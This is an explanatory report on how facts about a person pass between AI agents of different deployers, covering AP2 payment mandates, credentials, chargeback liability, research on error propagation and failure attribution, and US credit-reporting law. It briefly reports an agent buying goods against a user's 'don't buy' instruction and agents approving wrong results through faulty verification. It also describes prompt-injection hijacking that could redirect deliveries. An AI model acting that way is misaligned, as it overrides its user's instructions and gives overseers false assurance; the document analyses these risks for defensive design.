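A request for documents would have exposed many of Mossack Fonseca's gaps at once, but it would have been a weaker test at Deutsche Bank. The Moscow front office had collected papers for the London-side customers, and although some files lacked documents, others could have passed with a CV and an unverified passport copy. Finding the problem required checking whether the papers supported the trading, and comparing customers' files, since several customers shared owners, directors or addresses.

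Clearer job descriptions might have helped Deutsche Bank, which had staff who could have done the checks if someone had assigned them the work and given them time. Such descriptions would have helped Mossack Fonseca less. Its registered agent in the BVI already answered to the regulator there, but the agent could not make a Swiss adviser find a client who had vanished.

A deployer that splits its work among several agents is closer to Deutsche Bank. Suppose deployer C has one agent that receives applications, another that checks the forms and a third that opens accounts. The third may treat Amara's date of birth as verified because it came from C's own system, even though the second agent checked only that the field contained a date. A mistyped year would pass that check.

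## Signed mandates in agent payments

When deployer C receives a date of birth as a bare entry in a form, it can't tell from the entry who checked it. Payment companies have begun to attach evidence of who checked a fact to the information that agents pass on. They care most about authority, meaning whether the person agreed to the purchase, and they try to prove it with signed mandates.

The main example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules that Google announced in September 2025. Google says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it wants the protocol to stay independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards, is now developing AP2, along with a contribution from Mastercard. The current specification is version 0.2.

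### Two mandates, each open or closed

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods. A payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed one authorizes a specific basket or amount. If Amara is present when the purchase is completed, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she is not, she approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

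The specification's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page takes control of a language model, so they treat the agent as a potential attacker. The screen where Amara gives her approval, called the trusted surface, must therefore run on ordinary code with no language model, and so must every check of a mandate.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two ways to sign Amara's approval. In the first, an outside issuer such as her bank has already given her a digital credential, and her approval produces a signature from the key tied to it. In the second, the agent's provider shows her the mandate, obtains her consent and signs with its own key. The second method is simpler to set up, but each merchant must decide which agent providers to trust.

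Under the second arrangement, the merchant has deployer A's word that Amara agreed, much as a broker with an introduction certificate had Solo's word that Solo had checked a client. In a dispute about a mistake by A's agent, the main evidence would come from A. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key where the agent can't access it, which protects against a hijacked agent but not against a careless or dishonest provider.

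### One purchase from request to receipt

The AP2 documents include sample records for a pair of gold sneakers. With Amara as the shopper, the purchase would go like this:

1. Amara asks her assistant for limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate, which names that item and one merchant, and an open payment mandate with a maximum of $200.
2. The trusted surface shows her both drafts, confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and obtains the signatures. The mandates expire after an hour and work only with her assistant's key. She can now leave.
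3. The assistant fills a basket. The merchant sends back a signed checkout, which lists the sneakers at $199 with the shipping and return terms.
4. The assistant signs a closed payment mandate for $199 and sends it, with the open one, to the credential provider, a company such as a digital wallet that holds her card details. The credential provider verifies the signatures, compares the amount and the payee with her limits, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
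5. The assistant sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks that the closed mandate matches its current basket and that the basket fits what Amara allowed, and then starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token covers this checkout and processes the payment.
7. The merchant signs a checkout receipt and the processor signs a payment receipt. Each receipt identifies the closed mandate it answers.

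Hashes link these records. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and any change to the record produces a different code. The payment mandate contains the hash of the merchant's checkout, so someone who stole the mandate could not use it to pay for another basket. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and rechecks the signatures. If the hashes match and the signatures are valid, the records are good evidence of what the trusted surface showed Amara and what each company received.

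The documents sometimes describe the mandates as signed by the user. In the sample, however, the open mandates are signed with the agent provider's key and the closed ones with the assistant's key. The shopper doesn't sign anything in that purchase with a key of their own.

### Which facts about Amara carry a signature

| Fact about Amara | Where it appears | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and merchants she accepts | Open checkout mandate | Amara's credential key, or the agent provider |
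| Her price limit | Open payment mandate | Amara's credential key, or the agent provider |
| Approval of the final basket | Closed mandates | As above if she is present; her agent if she is not |
| Her card | Payment mandate, and a card credential if she has one | Whoever signs the mandate; the card credential's issuer |
| Delivery address | No field of its own; the merchant may add it to the checkout | The merchant, if it adds it |
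| Date of birth, income, occupation | No field | Nobody |

The mandates handle the spending limit well. AP2 can express both parts of the limit that the broker's agent shortened: a maximum of €500 for each purchase made in Amara's absence and a total budget of €2,000. If the assistant tried to make a €600 purchase without her, the check would fail, and the merchant or credential provider could send the purchase back for her direct approval. Anyone who changed the limit in transit would invalidate the signature. A company that receives a type of limit it does not recognise must treat the check as failed.

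Developers can still make mistakes when they write the limit down. AP2 states the maximum for one purchase in cents and the total budget in whole currency units, so €2,000 is 200000 in the first field and 2000 in the second. AP2's short example for the single-purchase maximum is 100.50, which the field's definition does not allow.

The delivery address is less secure. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the merchant's shopping protocol, and the sample checkout contains no address. The assistant would presumably send the address in an ordinary message. If the merchant then copies it into the checkout, the signature shows which address the merchant received, but not whether Amara lives there. None of the limits defined in version 0.2 restricts the address. Unless the merchant had some other check, a hijacked agent could therefore have the sneakers sent to a stranger and still satisfy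 every limit Amara set. If Amara approved the final basket herself, she could notice a wrong address on the screen.

Any date of birth or income figure would also have to be sent outside the mandates. The payment mandate has an optional field for risk signals that the trusted surface collected, but AP2 does not define what goes in it. The mandates cover only buying and paying. The specification allows new mandate types, so someone could define one for opening an account, but version 0.2 does not include one.

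### What a signature cannot establish

A valid signature shows whose key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. Suppose deployer A's assistant misreads Amara's year of birth as 1978 and A signs the record. The broker's agent and deployer C's agent can both verify the signature, but the year will still be wrong. The signature may even do some harm if C's staff assume that a signed record has been checked.

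Proof that a person authorised a transaction also doesn't establish their identity or circumstances. If Amara's assistant orders wine, a mandate can prove that she authorised the order and the price, but the merchant has to establish in some other way that she is old enough to buy it. Likewise, a bank that received a valid mandate to open an account would still have no reliable information about her address or income.

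A mandate can even be wrong about what the user authorised. The assistant drafts it, and AP2 does not specify how the assistant works out what the user wants. If Amara asked for size 8, but the assistant wrote size 9 and she approved the screen without noticing, every record would show that she authorised size 9. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, proposes a partial remedy in which the agent provider keeps the original request as well as the structured limits, so that investigators can compare the two. This would expose the error, though a merchant that had relied on the approved version could fairly object to paying for the mistake.

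### A credential from the original issuer

C can get better evidence of Amara's date of birth if the body that established the fact signs it. A state identity wallet is an app that holds credentials signed by public authorities. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, a European project testing such wallets, see the EU's version as a foundation for trust in AI agents.

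In the credential format that AP2 uses, the issuer joins each fact to a random string, called a salt, and hashes the pair. It then signs the list of hashes. When C asks for Amara's date of birth, her wallet reveals that date and its salt and keeps the other facts hidden. C hashes the date and salt again and looks for the result in the signed list. If anyone has changed the birth year from 1987 to 1978, the hash will not be there. Without the salt, anyone could find her date of birth by hashing all of the roughly 40,000 possible dates for living people. The wallet also signs a one-time number supplied by C, which prevents someone else from reusing a copy of what the wallet sent.

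An agent's report is much weaker evidence than the credential itself, even if it contains the same date. Suppose the assistant opens the credential, reads the date and sends C the message "born in 1987". C then has only deployer A's word, even if A signs the message. To keep the benefit of the credential, the agents have to pass on the credential itself, or C has to ask Amara's wallet directly. The broker's agent then can't introduce an error by retyping the date.

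C no longer depends on how carefully deployer A reads documents, but errors are still possible. The state's register may be wrong, an address may have changed since the state issued the credential, or someone else may be holding Amara's unlocked phone.

No single issuer can vouch for everything C wants to know. An employer, a bank or a tax office would have to sign an income figure. The assistant inferred "self-employed", so that label has no original issuer. C could reasonably treat such inferences as guesses until someone with direct knowledge confirms them.

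One of AP2's examples already combines two signers. A card credential signed by its issuer reveals the card's last four digits, its network and an identifier, and a single approval covers both the credential and the mandates. According to the AP2 documents, other formats, including the one for mobile driving licences, could be used in the same way. A merchant could in principle ask for proof of age alongside the mandate, but version 0.2 does not require merchants to do so.

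### Who bears the loss

AP2 provides evidence but does not assign liability. In a dispute, a card network could compare the mandate with the customer's complaint and would then apply its own rules to decide who pays. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an American law firm's analysis, likewise finds that the relevant rules are in Visa's and Mastercard's operating regulations and in technical standards, since no statute or court decision deals specifically with AI agents.

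Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) gives a detailed account of those rules. Chargeflow sells merchants help with chargebacks, the refunds that a cardholder's bank can force through the card system, so it has an interest in stressing the merchant's risk. By its account, the loss usually falls as follows:

- Amara denies authorising the purchase, and the agent used ordinary card details. The merchant bears the loss, as it would for any online sale without further authentication.
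- She denies authorising it, but the agent was verified under a card network's agent programme and paid with a token. Her bank typically bears the loss.
- She accepts that the agent acted for her but complains that it bought the wrong thing. The merchant bears the loss unless it can show that the order matched both the mandate and its own listing.
- The agent paid in stablecoins. By default, nobody can reverse the payment.

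The second case resembles the American rule that excuses a bank for reasonable reliance, since a merchant that used the approved checks does not bear the fraud loss. Unlike that rule, the card system also names the party that pays instead. The network rules do not charge the company that runs the agent in any of these cases, even if its software made the mistake. That company owes only what its contracts or the general law require. Under the terms for ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some American subscribers in November 2026, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

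Chargeflow reports that the 24 October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if she had made the payment herself. *Four stories about the same purchase*, published by TinyFish, another vendor, describes the rule in the same way. A neighbouring rule allows the agent to buy only within criteria the cardholder has set. Read literally, the two rules together would make Amara responsible for a purchase that Visa had forbidden her agent to make.

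The practical effect is hard to predict. Visa sets no separate dispute procedure for agent purchases and does not explain how a bank should weigh the new rule. A network's rule also cannot remove Amara's statutory rights. American law limits her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card, which means use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. Regulators have not applied that definition to AI agents. If her agent spent $900 against a limit of $200, a signed mandate would help her show that it lacked actual authority, but the merchant might argue that it had apparent authority.

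American Express deals with the same problem by accepting some of the cost. In April 2026 it announced protection for eligible cardholders against charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. It did not explain in the announcement whether merchants would share that cost.

### The gaps that critics found in 2026

Luitel describes a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using an access permission the person approved weeks earlier. The retailer's record shows a valid order, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's record shows a charge. All three records can be accurate, and the dispute stays open because nothing links the charge to the instruction.

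AP2 would address much of this, since an agent with no mandate to buy would fail the merchant's check. But UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol for shopping by agents, applies the mandates only if the merchant and the agent's platform have both declared support. Otherwise, an old permission may still be enough to complete the order.

AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep mandates and receipts or how anyone can retrieve them, though it lists which companies may be able to produce each one. Visa's rules, as Chargeflow describes them, require an order confirmation to stay available for at least 120 days, compared with the five years British anti-money-laundering rules generally set for customer-check records. If a wrong fact came to light a year after the purchase, the mandate that explained it might no longer exist.

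Neither AP2 nor the card networks have worked out what happens when one agent passes a task to another, and payment rules alone cannot settle liability in such chains. AP2 version 0.2 excludes the transfer of a mandate between shopping agents from its scope, so it has no rules for the role the broker's agent plays in Amara's chain. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that when agents pay other agents in chains, there is "no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong".

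The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports a similar complaint from a company that sells dispute services. The company says card networks are launching agent programmes before anyone has built a system to resolve the disputes. Vendors stand to gain from that argument, so it is more persuasive coming from Visa, which has good reason to reassure its customers.

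Work on some of the gaps has begun. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card specifications, has published a draft framework for card payments made by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would give the parties to a payment a way to obtain information about what the consumer authorised, which they do not routinely exchange today. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do, but Luitel points out that it would not expressly require those records to be linked across companies. The federal standards institute, NIST, has started with agents that operate inside one organisation and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

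### "Know your agent" and the pilots

Banks and card companies call checks on the software that contacts them "know your agent", after "know your customer". Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, on what a bank needs to learn: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" In September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on a common framework to let a card network or wallet recognise an agent that another had already approved. They are working through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

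Despite the name, these questions concern the software, its operator and its authority, and do not cover what customer due diligence (CDD) covers. A bank could answer all of them and, like Mossack Fonseca, still know little about the person behind the intermediary.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) says a service should do more than identify the agent. On every request that matters, the service would check the operator's signature, check that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and apply its own limits, such as capping spending or asking the person again. It would then send the person a receipt so she could challenge the result.

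Loosemore expects that many agents will carry no evidence at all. An agent working inside Amara's own browser may look the same to a service as Amara does, and the service can't demand a signature from software it can't detect. Limits on the action protect her whether or not the agent carries evidence. For example, if a service asked Amara to confirm before it opened an account, the question would reach her whether the application came from her, her assistant or an agent several steps away. The service would have to reserve such questions for decisions with serious consequences, or she would gain little from using an agent. Loosemore regards payments as a sign that signed permissions can work, but doubts whether they will suit benefits, health or housing.

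Companies moved agent payments from demonstrations to live use in 2026. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were buying from participating European merchants on cardholders' instructions. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two further pilots in November. In one, which is live, an agent pays approved invoices between businesses. Billtrust, the supplier's platform, authenticates the agent with a Visa protocol, and BILL, a payment company, then completes the payment.

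The second pilot involved Hyundai Card, a South Korean card issuer, and Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business. A Hyundai Card agent managed the company's euro balance and could request currency trades under a signed mandate. A Kinexys agent verified that agent's identity and authority, compared each request with the mandate, and could then execute the trade, refuse it or pass it to a person. The last option is useful because a relying agent that can only accept or refuse has no good response to a doubtful request.

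Neither pilot has shown how well its checks work. The reported result of the Kinexys pilot is that the partners completed its first phase, and Daly gives no figures for either pilot on wrongly refused requests, mistaken payments or disputes. Visa's July announcement establishes that purchases took place, but not how often they went wrong.

The two November pilots also did not test the hardest parts of Amara's case. The buyer had already approved the invoices, and Hyundai Card wrote and managed its own mandate for dealings with one known counterparty. Kinexys plans to test one agent dealing with many counterparties in later phases. As Daly describes the pilots, neither required an agent to judge a fact about a private individual that a third company had collected.

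## Experiments on wrong information passing between agents

A signature can show deployer C who sent Amara's date of birth, but C's agent still has to notice if the date is wrong. If it doesn't, someone has to trace the error to its source later. Researchers have tested both tasks since 2025. In these tests, agents often accepted another agent's mistake even when they had evidence against it, and the best tools for tracing a failure identified the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases.

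### Correct answers replaced by wrong ones

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested a single handoff between two agents. The first drafted an answer to a question. The second received the draft, along with evidence such as relevant passages or a database's layout, and gave the final answer. The researchers compared the second agent's answers with and without the draft, using five sets of questions and five models in that role, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6.

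In 2,667 cases the receiving model could answer correctly from the evidence alone. Seeing the draft turned 297 of those answers, or 11 per cent, into wrong ones. For the worst combination of model and question set, the figure was 32 per cent. These rates include cases in which the draft was right, so the rate after a wrong draft must be higher. The researchers looked closely at 82 of the answers that became wrong, and 77 repeated the draft's mistake.

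Deployer C's agent could fail in the same way if it had a passport scan showing 1987 and a message from the broker's agent with the year 1978. But comparing two dates is probably easier than most of the test questions, so the rates may not apply here.

Several obvious remedies did little:

- On two question sets, labelling the draft "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference.
- Telling the receiving agent to give priority to its own evidence did not help.
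- Neither did letting it answer before it saw the draft.
- Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the models typically cited the right evidence and then gave the draft's answer anyway.

Marking Amara's details as unverified may reduce deployer B's legal risk, but the result for labels suggests that it may not make C's agent any more careful.

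Pointing to the exact location of the error helped most, but this requires having already found the error. Removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, while removing correct ones lowered it by 21 to 25 points. A filter that deletes suspicious messages therefore has to be right most of the time to avoid lowering accuracy. Gong and colleagues put the break-even point at 66 per cent correct deletions for database queries and 94 per cent for one set of reading questions.

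That is hard to achieve when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 dates of birth are wrong, and a filter catches all 10 but also flags 1 per cent of the correct ones. It would flag about 20 dates, half of them correct, and miss both thresholds. C would do better to have its agent ask for the document when the filter flags a date, because a false alarm would only cause a delay.

GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, wrote most of the drafts. Stronger models wrote fewer wrong drafts, but the wrong ones still displaced correct answers.

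### Errors in larger teams

Amara's details go through two handoffs, and other chains may be longer. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one false statement into teams of agents that read each other's output over several rounds. By the end, between 82 and 100 per cent of the agents were repeating or relying on it, depending on who could read whose messages.

The researchers fitted a simple model to these results, in which β is the chance that an agent holding the error passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it. An agent that reads *k* others, all mistaken, adopts the error in that round with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. Where every agent could read every other, β was 0.37, so an agent reading three mistaken agents had about a 75 per cent chance of adopting the error each round. In a layered chain, the layout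 most like Amara's, β was 0.92, so an error would survive two handoffs about 85 per cent of the time.

Agents rarely recovered, with a fitted δ of at most 2.5 per cent a round in any layout. But the final percentages probably overstate the risk in Amara's case, because these teams kept rereading the same material, whereas the broker's agent might send her details only once.

Counting how many agents have accepted an error is also difficult. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a test with a travel-planning team and found that when agents reported a teammate's mistake, the software judge had penalised them as if they had made it. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding statements that explicitly rejected the error.

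A deployer may be able to estimate the danger before connecting its agent to others. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to faulty input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through six team designs. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a plain statistical forecast. Deployer C could test its own agent this way, but a forecast for Amara's whole chain would also need measurements from A and B.

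### Agents acting for different people

Most experiments use agents that work for the same user and can see the same material. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines a situation closer to Amara's, in which agents act for different people or organisations, hold private documents and can communicate only by message. It covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, using Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6.

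No run was found in which an agent reopened a source or asked again to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but otherwise they checked claims only when the procedure forced them to, for example through an automatic comparison of two sets of figures.

In one scenario, an agent needed the result of the 2026 football World Cup final, and only one of its colleagues could reach the web. Its built-in search tool failed, so that colleague honestly but wrongly reported that it had no access. A different command would have worked, as it did for another model in the same role. The team never found the result.

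Some agents were more careful. One began its reply by noting that it had only one email and none of the other documents in the case. In a contract negotiation, the buyer's agent compared its terms with the seller's line by line before filing them.

The finding shows only that these agents did not check facts unprompted, not that agents can't check them. Deployer C could instruct its agent to request the passport every time. Software did much of the labelling, and people verified the labels that mattered most, so the researchers may have missed some checks the agents made. They make no claim about how often each failure occurs.

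Forty-eight of the scenarios involved customer records, and these most closely resemble one agent passing personal facts to another. A coordinating agent had to resolve a customer's request using records that other agents held, then have the customer database updated. In one case, a legal specialist reported that a discount was approved on conditions, including a 7 per cent cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never passed the conditions to the agent in charge of the database, so the final record lacked them. The broker's agent made much the same mistake when it shortened Amara's limit to "€2,000".

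But these were the terms of a business deal, not a private person's age or income. The researchers also measured whether private details leaked, not whether an agent would notice a wrong one. A direct test would give an account-opening agent a passport scan and a conflicting birth year from another company's agent, then count how often the account-opening agent stopped to ask about the mismatch.

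### Missing checks and failed checks

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 logs into 14 types. In the October 2025 version of the study, withheld information accounted for 0.85 per cent of failures, and missing or incomplete verification for 8.2 per cent. Incorrect verification, in which an agent checked a wrong result and approved it, accounted for 9.1 per cent.

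The low figure for withheld information may be due to the tasks used. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same 14 types to small models, in tests that included facts known to only one agent. The models withheld information in 18.5 per cent of conversations, and in 18.7 per cent after training meant to improve collaboration. These are shares of conversations rather than of failures, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Amara's chain is more like the second study, since the assistant may be the only agent that knows her address is three years old.

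Adding a verification step improved task success by 15.6 per cent in one test by Cemri and colleagues. The benefit depends on how good the check is. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in 66 per cent of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 14 per cent of successful ones. Two other models showed similar gaps. Harder tasks could produce both more bad checks and more failures, so the gap doesn't prove that bad checks caused the failures.

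*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It examines 3,211 failed runs and attributes failure less to agents' initial mistakes than to their inability to repair, verify and agree afterwards.

Checks outside the agents look more promising. Xie and colleagues added a layer that traced individual claims through the agents' messages and intervened when a false one began to spread. It prevented the error from taking hold in at least 89 per cent of runs. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules that test, at each handoff, whether required fields are present and whether details stay consistent between agents. If deployer C made "conditions on the limit" a required field, such a rule would catch the broker's omission, but not a misread birth year.

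### Naming the agent and the step

If Amara complains, the three deployers might pool their logs and ask a language model to find the error. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed tasks, to test how well language models do this. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs come from teams that an algorithm assembled, each for a single task, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a five-agent team designed by people.

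The benchmark task is to identify which agent made the "decisive error" and at which step. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow properly, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were at first unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels.

With GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2 per cent. The model was better at finding the agent when it read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when it read the log step by step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

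Results have improved since. The table shows percentages correct when the model did not know the right answer to the original task.

| Source | Method and model | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | Step by step, Opus 5 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
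| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | Influence graphs, Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

Much of the gain seems to come from better models, since the same simple method did much better when Opus 5 replaced GPT-4o. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) then improved accuracy in finding the step by about 13 points for the assembled teams. For Magentic-One, it reports that the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* was best at naming the agent, with 72.4 per cent accuracy. Even the best methods missed the exact step in about seven of ten Magentic-One failures.

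*DeFA* (2026) reports that one step-by-step method identified the exact step where a mistake occurred with 27.2 per cent accuracy, and came within three steps with 60.9 per cent accuracy. An approximate location is often good enough for an engineer, but in Amara's chain, being three steps off could mean confusing deployer A's mistake with deployer B's.

The methods were better at identifying which agent was most often at fault than which agent caused a particular failure. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. So C might learn from a year of complaints that one broker's agent is unreliable, and still be unable to show that this agent caused Amara's problem.

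These scores are probably higher than C could expect in practice. The tested model had a log from one system, for a task already known to have failed. Amara's records are split among three companies, and nobody may realise that anything went wrong until she complains. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal, and that models acting as judges disagree about the type of failure.

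### One failure, several causes

A perfect score on Who&When would not show who should be accountable to Amara. Suppose the assistant misread her year of birth and C never looked at the passport. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the bad result, but the correct answer on the benchmark is the assistant, because the scoring convention is to pick the earliest such mistake. A lawyer would have no reason to adopt that convention. Under the British rule on reliance, a bank in C's position would be liable for the missing check.

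*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also rejects the idea that there is a single correct culprit. Its benchmark records which step each annotator blamed and why. Who&When Pro, a newer version of the original benchmark, makes the cause of each failure more certain by introducing it deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers inserted a known error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 examples. This method is good for testing tools, but it leaves out cases in which two companies were each careless. For those cases, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring how much each party's decisions raised the probability of harm.

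### How much of the chain the records preserve

Tracing an error depends on the system's records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how well those records identify who is responsible for an action. Each action has a true chain of responsibility from the agent that carried it out back to the person who started the task. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the records show the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the records show, counting back from the agent that carried out the action and stopping at the first gap.

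Suppose C's agent takes three actions for Amara. The true chain for each action has four links: C's agent, the broker's agent, the assistant and Amara.

| Action | What the records show | Links counted |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the account | The whole chain | 4 |
| Issues a card | C's agent and the broker's agent | 2 |
| Sets an overdraft | C's agent and the assistant, but nothing from the broker | 1 |

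Completeness is one in three (33 per cent), and average depth is 7 ÷ 3, about 2.3 links. The overdraft counts as one link even though the assistant's record survives, because nothing connects that record to C's. If the three counts were 2, 2 and 3, the average depth would be the same, but completeness would be zero and nobody could trace any of the actions back to Amara.

These chains trace how the task was delegated, but the fact may have taken a different route. If the assistant copied Amara's date of birth from an old loyalty-card account, the shop that recorded it would not appear in the chain because it delegated nothing. Nian and colleagues also describe a broader version that maps whose output influenced whose action, which would include the shop if it covered outside sources. *BLADE* (2026) takes a related approach, looking for the cause of a failure by auditing what information each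 agent used.

Nian and colleagues do not report either measure for a working system, but they do show that good logging can add little delay. A tool that some of them built checked each action an agent took through other software and made a signed record of it, with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But the tool recorded only the agent that acted and its current session, not the full chain of agents behind the request. How several companies could combine their partial records into one finding remains an open problem.

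The researchers also tested a way to reconstruct the chain of agents when logs are missing. Each agent's wording carries a hidden statistical pattern that an investigator with the key can detect. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all the agents' names removed, it identified the right agent only 22 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4 per cent for other methods. The technique works on passages of text, and a four-digit year of birth is probably too short to carry a detectable pattern.

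## Credit reporting and data protection law: duties owed to the person described

Even if the three deployers worked out which agent misread Amara's year of birth, AML rules would do little to help her. Those rules protect the financial system, and a fine on deployer C would not compensate her. Credit reporting law in the United States and data protection law in Europe instead create duties to the person described. Both let her find out what a company holds about her and have errors corrected, and sometimes entitle her to compensation.

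### The American chain of three

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970, when companies already kept files on millions of people for lenders, insurers and employers. The bill's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, told the Senate about one company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, marital trouble and morals, and much of the material came from neighbours. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed against the hiring-software company Eightfold, recounts this history.

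The Act distinguishes three parties. A furnisher, such as a card company, supplies facts about a person. A consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, compiles them and sells reports. A user, such as a lender or employer, buys a report and uses it to make a decision.

| Party | Accuracy | Disputes | Decision against the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnisher | Must not supply facts it knows or has good reason to believe are wrong, and must correct errors it discovers | Must investigate when the agency passes on a dispute | No duty, unless it is also the user |
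| Agency | Must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" | Must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and remove what it cannot verify | Must show the person her file on request |
| User | No general duty to check the report | No duty | Must tell her, name the agency, and explain her rights to a free copy and to dispute it |

An employer must also get the applicant's written permission before it gets a report. It must give her a copy before it acts on the report, so that she can object while the job is still open.

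The user's position is nearly the reverse of deployer C's under AML rules. A British bank that relies on another firm's check is responsible for that check, whereas an American lender may generally rely on a credit report without verifying it. The lender must, however, tell an applicant if a report led to her rejection. Without that notice, her other rights have little practical value, because she has no reason to ask for the report.

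The furnisher's duty to supply accurate facts is limited. U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of furnishers of information to consumer reporting agencies* (2018) bans supplying facts that the furnisher "knows or has reasonable cause to believe" are inaccurate. If an assistant misreads a scan, the misreading does not give its deployer reasonable cause to believe the resulting fact is inaccurate. A furnisher can also avoid that test by giving consumers an address for complaints, and it then breaks the ban only if someone has written to that address about a fact that is wrong.

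Individuals also cannot sue over that ban, which only public authorities enforce. The U.S. Code separately requires a furnisher to investigate disputes, and a person can sue if it fails to investigate one that the agency has passed on. Amara would therefore have to complain to the agency before suing, even if she knew which furnisher had made the mistake. Most federal courts also do not let individuals sue a user for failing to give notice of an adverse decision.

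Earlier recipients of a report learn of a correction only if the person asks the agency to notify them. The agency must then notify any business she names that received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for employment.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Notice to Furnishers of Information* states that these duties fall on everyone who furnishes information to a consumer reporting agency, so they are not limited to financial firms. A company that runs a personal assistant would have them too if its assistant reported facts to a credit bureau.

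### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer got a credit report on him from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus. The report included a warning that his name matched one on the Treasury's sanctions list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car in her own name.

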